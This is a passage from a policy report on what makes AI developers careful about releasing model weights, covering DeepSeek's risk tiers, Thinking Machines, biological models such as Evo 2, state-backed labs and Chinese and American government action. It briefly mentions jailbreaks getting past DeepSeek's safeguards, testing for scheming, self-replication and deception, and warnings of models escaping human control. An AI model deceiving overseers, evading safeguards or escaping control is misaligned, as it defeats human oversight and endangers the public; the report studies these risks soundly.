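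At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. A new ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts if needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

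Approval for hosted access does not count as approval to publish the weights. DeepSeek can therefore sell an L3 model through its own service while keeping the weights closed.

The tiers depend on what other developers do. If Moonshot published a model better at hacking, a DeepSeek model could fall from L2 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer, and DeepSeek would no longer need the committee's approval. OpenAI's reasoning about the marginal risk of gpt-oss had the same weakness. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this weakness by requiring the company to estimate each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to a risk.

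### Why DeepSeek became more cautious

DeepSeek's growing wealth is one possible explanation for its AI risk management policy. The news outlet Yicai reported in November 2026 that 31 investors had emerged in a funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion), and that Liang would keep control. The report's headline was still phrased as a question about whether the deal had gone through. It appears alongside a later article by 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If the deal had gone through, DeepSeek could pay for a $10 billion harm, and in Shavell's model it would have as much reason for care as any richer company. The policy appeared two weeks after the report, as this explanation would predict.

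But Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese technology giants that had been rich for years, became more cautious at about the same time. 观察者网 notes that both had recently announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. Something other than a change in finances must explain their timing, and it may explain DeepSeek's too.

More capable models are the most obvious common cause. *Transformer* wrote in December 2025 that DeepSeek's V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open-weight developer that expected to match such a model would have reason to plan for it whether or not it had just raised money. DeepSeek's policy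 fits this explanation well, since it imposes almost no new restrictions on weaker models.

The Chinese government may also have influenced DeepSeek. It wants both openness and control, as Webster describes, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write the red lines.

The text reflects foreign regulation more clearly. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models lists the same four areas of risk, but adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Under the code, developers should also base release decisions on whether "systemic risks" are acceptable, and DeepSeek uses the same term in its policy's title. A company that wants European customers has reason to write a policy that European regulators will recognise. This incentive may explain the policy's form better than it explains DeepSeek's willingness to restrict its own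 releases.

DeepSeek may also have a commercial motive for withholding model weights, since new money could buy enough computing power to serve more customers directly. The models most likely to reach L3 would also earn the most through hosted access. Withholding their weights while selling access would raise DeepSeek's income, and the company could cite its safety policy as a respectable reason, so the decision would be weak evidence of caution.

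DeepSeek's wealth probably gave it more reason to care about a disaster, but the evidence does not show that wealth caused the policy. More capable models seem to explain the timing better, because they also explain the behaviour of Alibaba and Tencent.

### Thinking Machines and its Inkling models

Thinking Machines had money to protect before it published any model. In July 2026 it released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small, and explained why in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company considers safe open-weight models a public good, but thinks publishing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe.

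Thinking Machines' approach to release depends on whether the model is safe and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. Readiness depends on defences, including how quickly organisations fix security flaws. Defenders need capable models to prepare, but wider access also helps attackers. The company therefore proposes to widen access in stages. For example, it could first host the model and monitor its use, then let customers adapt it on the company's servers, and finally publish the weights. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too dangerous to publish now might become safe enough later as defences improve.

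DeepSeek's policy also allows a model's status to change over time. A model moves to a lower tier when rivals publish stronger ones, even if nobody is better protected. Thinking Machines would instead relax its restrictions when defences improve. Better defences are stronger evidence that the danger has fallen, but they are harder to measure.

Inkling was not at the frontier, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether it would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage, and FAR.AI, which looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Thinking Machines also trained the models further to see the worst they could do, much as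 OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines also noted that a model can add danger without being more capable than its rivals if it is easier to use or adapt. The company therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities more accessible. DeepSeek's tiers could miss this added danger because they mostly compare what models can do.

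A startup with a few months of money could not easily afford these tests, and they fit the prediction that a company with a large valuation will take more care. They also came before Inkling's release, whereas the published safety tests for R1 came after R1's release. But the comparison involves only two companies, and Thinking Machines did not have to give anything up because of Inkling's results. Its caution will be tested more when it gets bad results for a model that would attract more attention than Inkling.

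### What the companies can waive

Neither company has given outsiders the power to stop a release. Each has restricted itself, and each decides whether it has met its own conditions:

| Commitment | What the company has to do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tiers | Compare each model with its rivals in four risk areas | How to judge the results |
| DeepSeek's committee | Obtain approval for open releases at L2 and L3 | Who sits on the committee |
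| DeepSeek's safety margin | Record a margin before publishing the weights of an L3 model | How large the margin must be, and whether outsiders can see the analysis |
| Thinking Machines' stages | Widen access only as far as the evidence supports | How much evidence is enough |

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This could protect evaluators from managers in a hurry, but both work for DeepSeek, as do the committee's regular members. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with profit.

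DeepSeek can also change the policy, although the committee reviews major revisions. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the summary, 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website but reported no reason. Many developers had taken the policy as a sign that DeepSeek might stop publishing its models, so the company may have worried about its reputation for openness, or it may equally have wanted to correct the document. DeepSeek could still be following the policy internally, but outsiders can hardly hold it to a document it has withdrawn.

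DeepSeek's most useful promise for outsiders is to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, because they can check whether it does. The card must state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy and which risks it covered. It must also summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. 程 observes that the real test will be whether DeepSeek keeps up the tests without safeguards and how it measures the safety margin. A model card would not show whether DeepSeek's judgement was sound, but if its next major model arrives without one, outsiders will know that it broke the promise.

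## What do academic groups gain and risk by releasing models?

University researchers work for credit, because jobs, promotions and grants go to those who publish first and get cited. Their research groups have no investors or customers, so they mostly risk their reputations if a release causes harm.

Academic incentives matter most in biology, where university and non-profit teams build many of the models, including some of the strongest. These models learn from proteins or genomes (an organism's complete DNA) much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict which mutations cause disease and to design drugs and vaccines. Most are harmless, but someone could misuse a few to make a virus more dangerous.

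### Credit for sharing

A published model earns citations when other researchers build on it, and a model that nobody can download earns few citations this way. Of the 1,196 models surveyed in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 253 were adaptations of earlier ones. Researchers had built 58 of these on Meta's ESM-2 family of protein models and 15 on ProtBERT, which came from a university group in Munich.

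Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools openly, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. When one American national laboratory kept a detailed model of epidemics closed on its government sponsor's instructions, it had few journals it could publish in. Reviewers can often judge a new method from its code, so sharing need not include the model's weights. But anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

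Colleagues also object when a team withholds too much. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but DeepMind did not release the code with it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and that November DeepMind released the code and offered academics the weights. The protesters wanted to check the results and build on them. These are good scientific reasons for release, but scientists would have the same reasons to want a dangerous model released.

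A researcher can therefore lose far more from caution than they gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month safety review gives a rival a 15% chance of publishing first, which would halve the credit for the paper. On average, the researcher loses 7.5% of a paper's credit by doing the review. Suppose the review also cuts the chance of serious misuse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, that investigators would trace one such misuse in five to the model, and that the scandal would hurt the researcher as much as losing the credit for 20 papers. The review then prevents an average loss of about 0.4% of a paper's credit, roughly a twentieth of what the researcher loses by waiting. If journals required the same review from every group, rivals would have to wait too, and most of the loss from waiting would disappear.

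### Who would pay for the harm

A person harmed through a university's model would probably sue the university. In the United States and Britain, employers are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, and a university has far more money than a professor. The claim would be hard to win, because the victim would have to show that the researchers owed a duty of care to strangers and that the release caused the harm even though someone else misused the model. American state universities also have some immunity from lawsuits, and some AI laws exempt research.

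A rich university such as Stanford, which has an endowment of tens of billions of dollars, could pay most claims for damages. But a professor or doctoral student usually decides when to upload a model, and the university's wealth makes them more careful only if the university supervises them.

Legal worries may even discourage organisations from restricting access. Small organisations that had tried to control who could use their data and tools told Carter and Butchello about legal fees and possible liability. Restricting access means writing agreements and checking that users keep to them, and posting the files for everyone avoids much of that work.

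University ethics boards rarely assess the risks of releasing a model. In the United States, their main task is to protect people who take part in research, and a model trained on public bacterial genomes has no participants. Even when a board reviews a project, under federal rules it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, urged boards in *The protection of non-subjects from research harm* to identify and reduce risks to people outside the study as well. This advice was not binding, and it concerned living people likely to be exposed to risk from the research, who may be hard to identify when anyone can download the model.

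Biosafety committees, which check whether laboratory work is safe, can similarly miss a model's dangerous abilities. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, explain that oversight of biology has relied on things institutions can see, such as a grant proposal, a laboratory protocol or a shipment. A dangerous ability may instead lie in a model's weights, which other groups may be using before anyone reviews them.

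### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left some pathogens out of its training data, although no law required them to. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built the model with Nvidia and scientists from three universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms because of the ethical and safety risks. The team kept viruses that infect bacteria.

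In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), the Evo 2 team said it wanted to prevent people from using the model to create new or more dangerous diseases. The team also felt it had to share Evo 2 quickly because the model might help with human disease. It released the weights, code and training data together.

Trump and colleagues note that leaving out data as a precaution made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses and therefore less useful for some vaccine research. Evo 2's developers gave up some performance for safety, which is evidence of release caution, and fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain it.

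Later research suggests that leaving out training data gives limited protection once the weights are public. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2 without viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, especially those that infect humans, and stayed about as good at everything else. The effect was stronger in larger models. But further training on the missing kinds of data restored the lost performance with only modest computing power.

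Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, so their results may not carry over exactly to Evo 2, which learns from DNA. Leaving data out of training probably still stops people who lack the skill or the data to retrain a model, but it is a weaker defence against a competent team. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify publishing weights. The new results weaken that justification.

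Evo 2 also shows how little control a journal has over when a model is released. The team posted its preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, in February 2025. *Nature* published the final version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. If a reviewer had found a serious danger, the weights would already have been public for up to a year.

### How many biological models have safeguards?

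Few other teams report doing anything comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. Safeguards could include filtering the training data, blocking harmful outputs or restricting who can use the model. 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had tests for dangerous abilities.

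Even these figures overstate how common safeguards are in academic biology, because the survey includes general chatbots from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI found safeguards for 95% of those frontier language models but only 1.4% of the rest, or about 17 specialised models. Roughly six of the 17 had filtered training data.

Epoch AI found the models by searching three databases of scientific papers, which produced about 34,000 candidates. It used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest. Researchers checked by hand 72 notable models and every model that appeared to have a safeguard. They did not check most of the models that appeared to have none, so they may have missed some safeguards. A team may also take precautions without describing them in its paper. Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards worked.

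Universities produced the vast majority of the models whose makers Epoch AI could identify, although companies were more prominent among the notable ones. Most of the 1,196 models probably need no safeguards, since nearly half design proteins or small molecules, often for use as drugs. Releasing a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to its target is not reckless just because its makers wrote nothing about bioweapons. The low rate of risk assessment is more worrying, because a team that hasn't assessed its model can't know whether it needs safeguards. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities warned that developers often skip basic safety assessments, a practice the researchers said other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate.

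The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier survey that found that 3% of 375 biological tools had safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The 61.5% figure is partly circular, because the study counted easy access towards a tool's potential for misuse.

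### Alpaca and Apertus

Academics have also released general language models. In March 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca for less than $600 by training the smallest version of Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that academics needed such a model to study the faults of commercial chatbots. They also wrote that the model was not ready for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures.

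The team published its data and training recipe and put a demonstration online, with a content filter and a hidden mark that could help others identify the model's text. On 21 March it shut the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the code stayed public.

Taori and colleagues reasoned that publishing the code and data would add little risk once people knew the simple recipe. The Stanford team still withdrew the hosted version, the only one whose use it could monitor and control. Hosting a model costs money every day, while posting a file on a public website costs almost nothing. Carter and Butchello found the same problem in biology, where academics often lack the money, staff and computing power to manage access. A university group may therefore publish weights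 because it cannot afford to host the model.

Apertus had much more support. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, acknowledges a grant of computing time from the centre. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the project began because Switzerland had a new public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips. The developers wanted to show that a useful model could respect data rights, unlike many commercial models trained with little regard for who owns the data.

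The Apertus team trained its model only on openly available data. It removed material from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it, even if the request came after the data was gathered. It also filtered out personal information and trained the model to be less likely to repeat texts word for word. These steps took work and reduced the amount of usable data.

The Apertus team took care mainly over problems that copyright and privacy law already covers. Website owners and people whose personal data a model reveals can complain to a court or a regulator, and they know whom to complain about. Someone defrauded by a criminal using Apertus would have a much weaker claim against the team. The team's stated values may explain its choices as well as the law does, but Apertus is better evidence of care over training data than over misuse.

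### Can colleagues and funders make researchers careful?

Scientists have restrained themselves before without money at stake. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues largely observed it. Reputation can be a strong incentive in a small field where everyone knows who did what. But two years later the American National Institutes of Health required laboratories it funded to follow safety guidelines, so restraint no longer depended on peer pressure alone.

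More than 170 scientists have signed a 2024 statement on the responsible use of AI in protein design. They promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This could prevent harm when someone turns a design into a physical substance, but it does not restrict the release of models. All the models in Epoch AI's latest survey came out after the first scientists signed in March 2024, and few had documented safeguards. The statement therefore did not make safeguards normal across the field, though signatories may have kept their word, since most of the models' makers had probably not signed.

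Some conferences also ask about safety, but they rely on researchers to judge their own work. One checklist asks whether a paper describes safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse. In *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), researchers with a new way of designing biological molecules answered that the question did not apply because they had released no new model. They added that any code they released would include a warning to have experts review the designs. In *Protein Set Transformer*, an academic team considered its model of viruses low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Both judgements may be right, but the researchers who made them wanted to publish.

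Managed access, in which users must show who they are before they can use a tool, offers a way to publish without giving everything to everyone. Carter and Butchello propose four levels:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone |
| 2 | Broad model of many genomes, not tested in experiments | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
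| 3 | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity | Users who also show a scientific reason |
| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested in experiments | Users with a specific, verified project |

Under this scheme, developers could check users less strictly if they offered only hosted access. Evo 2 resembles the example at level 2, so its makers would have had to check users' identity and affiliation before giving them the weights. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks can favour rich, established institutions over legitimate researchers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries.

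Some evidence suggests that managed access has changed what scientists release. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from DNA suppliers' screening. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish openly, so Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, arranged for approved users to obtain them. *Science* still published the paper, so the researchers kept their credit. But the study was about biosecurity from the start, so they were more likely than most scientists to think of the danger.

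Funders could make such caution easier. The national laboratory with the epidemic model told Carter and Butchello that the decision would have been much harder without its sponsor's clear instruction. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes how CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is building stricter checks for riskier tools into its planned AI platform. Development has only just begun, so it is not yet known whether researchers will accept the limits.

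These efforts also depend on a small group of people and organizations. The philanthropy Sentinel Bio funded both Epoch AI's survey and Carter and Butchello's report. It is also CEPI's partner in the new scheme, on which Carter advises. Most funders still reward openness without asking for a risk assessment. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or low-cost hosting to developers who manage access properly. That would remove or reduce the cost that helped end the Alpaca demonstration, though researchers would still need journals to accept papers about models that not everyone can download.

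## Do governments behind AI labs make them more careful or less?

Some governments own AI labs or fund most of their work, and others can tell a private company what it may release. Government backing can weaken a lab's reasons for care, because the government may cover its losses and foreign victims may be unable to sue the lab. But governments also bear harm to their own people and systems, including harm that no court would make a company pay for.

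### Rescue, lawsuits and harm at home

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist Hungary could keep losing money because the government covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to keep costs down or fear a ruinous accident.

In the earlier example of a release that could cause $10 billion of harm, a developer with assets of $5 billion spends $32 million on care. If it sees a 60% chance that the government would cover its losses, a disaster would cost it $2 billion on average, so it spends $14 million. If it thinks a rescue is at least 80% likely, it spends nothing.

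A soft budget constraint also removes one reason to hurry, since a lab that can't go bankrupt doesn't need a successful launch to survive. A government that expects to pay for accidents can demand tests before a release, much as an insurer would. The danger is greatest when a lab can count on government money and nobody checks how it behaves.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a government would do to support an AI lab. Artzi thinks it is probably impossible to estimate fully how much Chinese labs depend on state subsidies. Even complete accounts would not show whether a government would rescue a lab, because it may rescue a company it never promised to support, as the American government rescued General Motors in 2009.

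Foreign victims face a separate obstacle, sovereign immunity, which generally prevents courts from hearing claims against another country's government. In the United States it also protects a foreign government's agencies and companies in which that government directly holds a majority of the shares. It doesn't cover commercial activity with a close enough link to the United States, so an American who bought access from a state-owned lab could probably sue it. A stranger hurt by someone who had downloaded the lab's free weights would have a harder case. American law allows some claims for injuries inside the country, but several courts have required the whole wrongful act to happen there, and the lab would have trained and tested its model in its own country.

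Missouri's lawsuit against China over Covid-19 shows how little suing a foreign government may achieve. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected nearly all of it, letting the state pursue only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. The next year a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion after China declined to appear, but to collect, Missouri must find Chinese government property that American law lets it seize. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't have a government's immunity from lawsuits. But a foreigner who won a case against one might still struggle to collect, because Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments.

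A government's reasons for care depend less on courts than a company's do. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, the government has to deal with the damage whether or not anyone can trace the model. Its share of the harm depends on how many of the victims live in its country. Suppose a release would do $10 trillion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population, and each government cared only about its own citizens. China has about 17% of the world's people, so its government would count about $1.7 trillion of the harm. The American government would count about $400 billion, and the government of the United Arab Emirates about $13 billion. A company that stood to lose $300 billion would have far more reason for care than the Emirati government, but less than the Chinese or American government.

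Real harm would be spread less evenly, and officials may care more about staying in power than about the people they govern. Still, the figures suggest that a small state whose lab publishes models for the whole world has little incentive to prevent harm, because nearly all the victims would be foreigners.

### What state-owned and state-funded labs have published

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. In May 2023 it published Falcon 40B and asked commercial users for a share of their revenue, but it dropped the royalty within about a week. It gave up the royalty so quickly that it probably wanted prestige and users more than income. That September it published Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models at the time. Its later Falcon models have mostly been much smaller.

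TII published little about dangerous uses of Falcon 180B. In the model card, TII warned that the model would carry stereotypes from the web and recommended that users add their own safeguards, but it reported no tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The model was well below the frontier, so the omission was less serious than it would be today. In May 2024 TII signed the safety commitments in Seoul, as did Mistral and Z.ai, but none of the three is on METR's list of developers that have published a safety policy.

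G42, another Abu Dhabi developer, is on that list. It has close ties to the emirate's ruling family and money from a state investment fund. It needs American chips, and when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security. The difference between TII and G42 may therefore have more to do with what each needs from abroad than with its links to Abu Dhabi.

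The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese government backs, has done much more safety research. It has published the weights of its InternLM language models and of Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI issued the framework from which DeepSeek later took its red lines. The laboratory also tested leading models from several developers for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line, but most reached the early-warning level for manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

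Another Chinese institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, publishes open models and helped host a meeting in March 2024 where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. A government that wants its whole industry to be safer has more reason than any single company to pay for safety research, and private companies can benefit from that research, as DeepSeek's use of the Shanghai framework shows. But the framework doesn't prove that the Shanghai laboratory holds back its own models. Those models have generally been less capable than those of the leading Chinese companies, so the laboratory has rarely had to choose between safety and an important release.

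### Private companies that Beijing can direct

Most of the strongest Chinese models come from private companies. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has raised money from state bodies as well as from Alibaba and Tencent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. It received major political recognition only after its V3 model attracted attention, when China's premier invited its founder to a government symposium.

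Meinhardt and colleagues trace official Chinese support for open-source AI to a 2017 national plan. Most of this support has been indirect, such as education, public research funding and computing infrastructure, though some local governments now offer money to organisations that work with open-source communities. The government also uses openness in its diplomacy, contrasting its offer to share AI with American chip controls and closed models, especially when it addresses developing countries.

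The Chinese government can also withdraw its favour. It began cracking down on the country's internet companies in late 2020, and some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced travel restrictions. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. A Chinese company therefore risks more than its assets and future profits if a release angers officials.

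Such pressure makes companies careful about what officials mind most. Chinese rules on political content influence how developers clean their data and train their models. DeepSeek met the state's political requirements, but its models were still easy to misuse. The American government's testing centre found them 12 times as susceptible on average as similar American models to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. The centre works for a rival government, but independent researchers also got past DeepSeek's safeguards easily.

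### Why Beijing has allowed open-weight releases

In August 2026 Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, asked why Beijing had not stopped companies from publishing weights, though it has legal and other means to do so. He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Chinese officials could also see considerable benefits in open models. DeepSeek showed that China was closer to the frontier than many people, probably including those officials, had believed. Foreigners who build on Chinese models may think better of China and buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices of American companies, which may appeal to leaders who resent American limits on chip sales.

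Webster doesn't take this as an unconditional commitment to openness. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", a phrase that goes back to the 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against losing control of it. A Chinese regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided exactly how to balance them.

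Webster considers four developments that might lead the Chinese government to restrict open releases. One is dissidents using open models to get around state controls. He thinks this is unlikely to worry officials much, because reaching many people on Chinese platforms involves identity checks and surveillance, the models already come with some political limits, and the strongest can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity.

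Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for caution. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger important Chinese systems if anyone could download it. American and British government evaluators rated recent Chinese models well below the best American ones at cyberattacks, though Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. China might also face accusations like those over Covid-19 if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe abroad.

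Even then, Webster expects officials to consider more than the model's abilities. China is already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by skilled states. An attacker also needs expertise and computing power, and it is unclear how many potential attackers have both, want to attack China, and lack only a better model. Officials who reason this way may act later than foreign observers expect.

A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon might also change officials' minds. They could require developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data or train models to refuse certain requests, without banning open releases. Webster thinks officials might find such measures sufficient. The evidence on protein models is less encouraging, because Maiwald and colleagues used modest computing power to restore abilities that filtering had removed.

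The remaining possibility is a serious incident with an advanced model, such as its escape from human control. In that case, China may benefit from being behind. Silicon Valley developers generally put the best open Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably meet any extraordinary danger first. Chinese officials might then have time to block a release, or to learn from the American response and allow it with specific safeguards.

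This advantage has limits. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so American experience can show what a model is able to do, but not what criminals would do with its weights after removing the safeguards. A Chinese company that published an equally capable model would be the first to see how criminals used it. Six months is also too short for slow-building harm to become visible, and the warning time shrinks as Chinese developers catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities.

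Meinhardt and colleagues reached a similar view in a December 2025 brief. They saw no sign of an imminent change in policy but thought a major incident or a threat to national security could make the government restrict open models quickly. Webster co-wrote the brief, so it is not independent support.

### Signs of a tighter Chinese policy

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that Beijing may act before any disaster. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they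 would take effect. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change.

In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China.

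A limit on foreign access would stop open-weight releases, because nobody can keep a published file inside one country. But its purpose could be to protect a national asset, regardless of the danger to the public. If a company could still sell a poorly tested model to anyone in China, the rule would keep model weights closed without making companies much more careful about releases. The reported discussions mainly concerned access and theft. Chinese companies nonetheless kept publishing large models that summer, including Alibaba's first open Max model.

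In November the government announced plans that concern safety more directly. China still had no single national law on AI, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but an official at the state planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive one. 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reports that the agency wants safety standards that cover an AI system from development to use, and will push developers to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try new applications under supervision with more room for mistakes.

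Incident reports could help officials catch harm that a company would rather hide. Standards that apply before release matter more for open-weight models, but the announcement did not say whether those standards would let officials stop a release.

The strongest official warning came the same month in 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

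Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said 青原's essay contained the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing AI development. 青原 wants firm red lines and human control, but also room for industry to experiment. 青原 does not mention withholding weights, and criticises countries that impose export controls in the name of security.

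The concern predates the essay. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, which did not rule out that future AI might copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other authorities issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. These guidelines are better evidence of pressure on companies than the general warnings, but they cover how agents behave in use, not who may download a model.

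### How Washington promoted open models and restricted a closed one

The American government has also pushed developers toward both more and less caution. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that treated open-weight models as a strategic asset. The Energy Department has since started an initiative to promote them.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two closed models it had released days earlier, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for cybersecurity specialists. The order came after officials reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

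Anthropic complained that the government had given it no specific details of the security concern behind its order (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). It also called the order disproportionate. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) described the order as a reversal of policy. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, while Mythos was available only to some trusted American organisations.

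The episode shows that a government can make even a wealthy lab more careful. Anthropic had already decided that Fable was ready for the public, and it added safeguards only after the order. But the order targeted foreigners, and officials were especially worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use American models. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model with the same weak safeguards.

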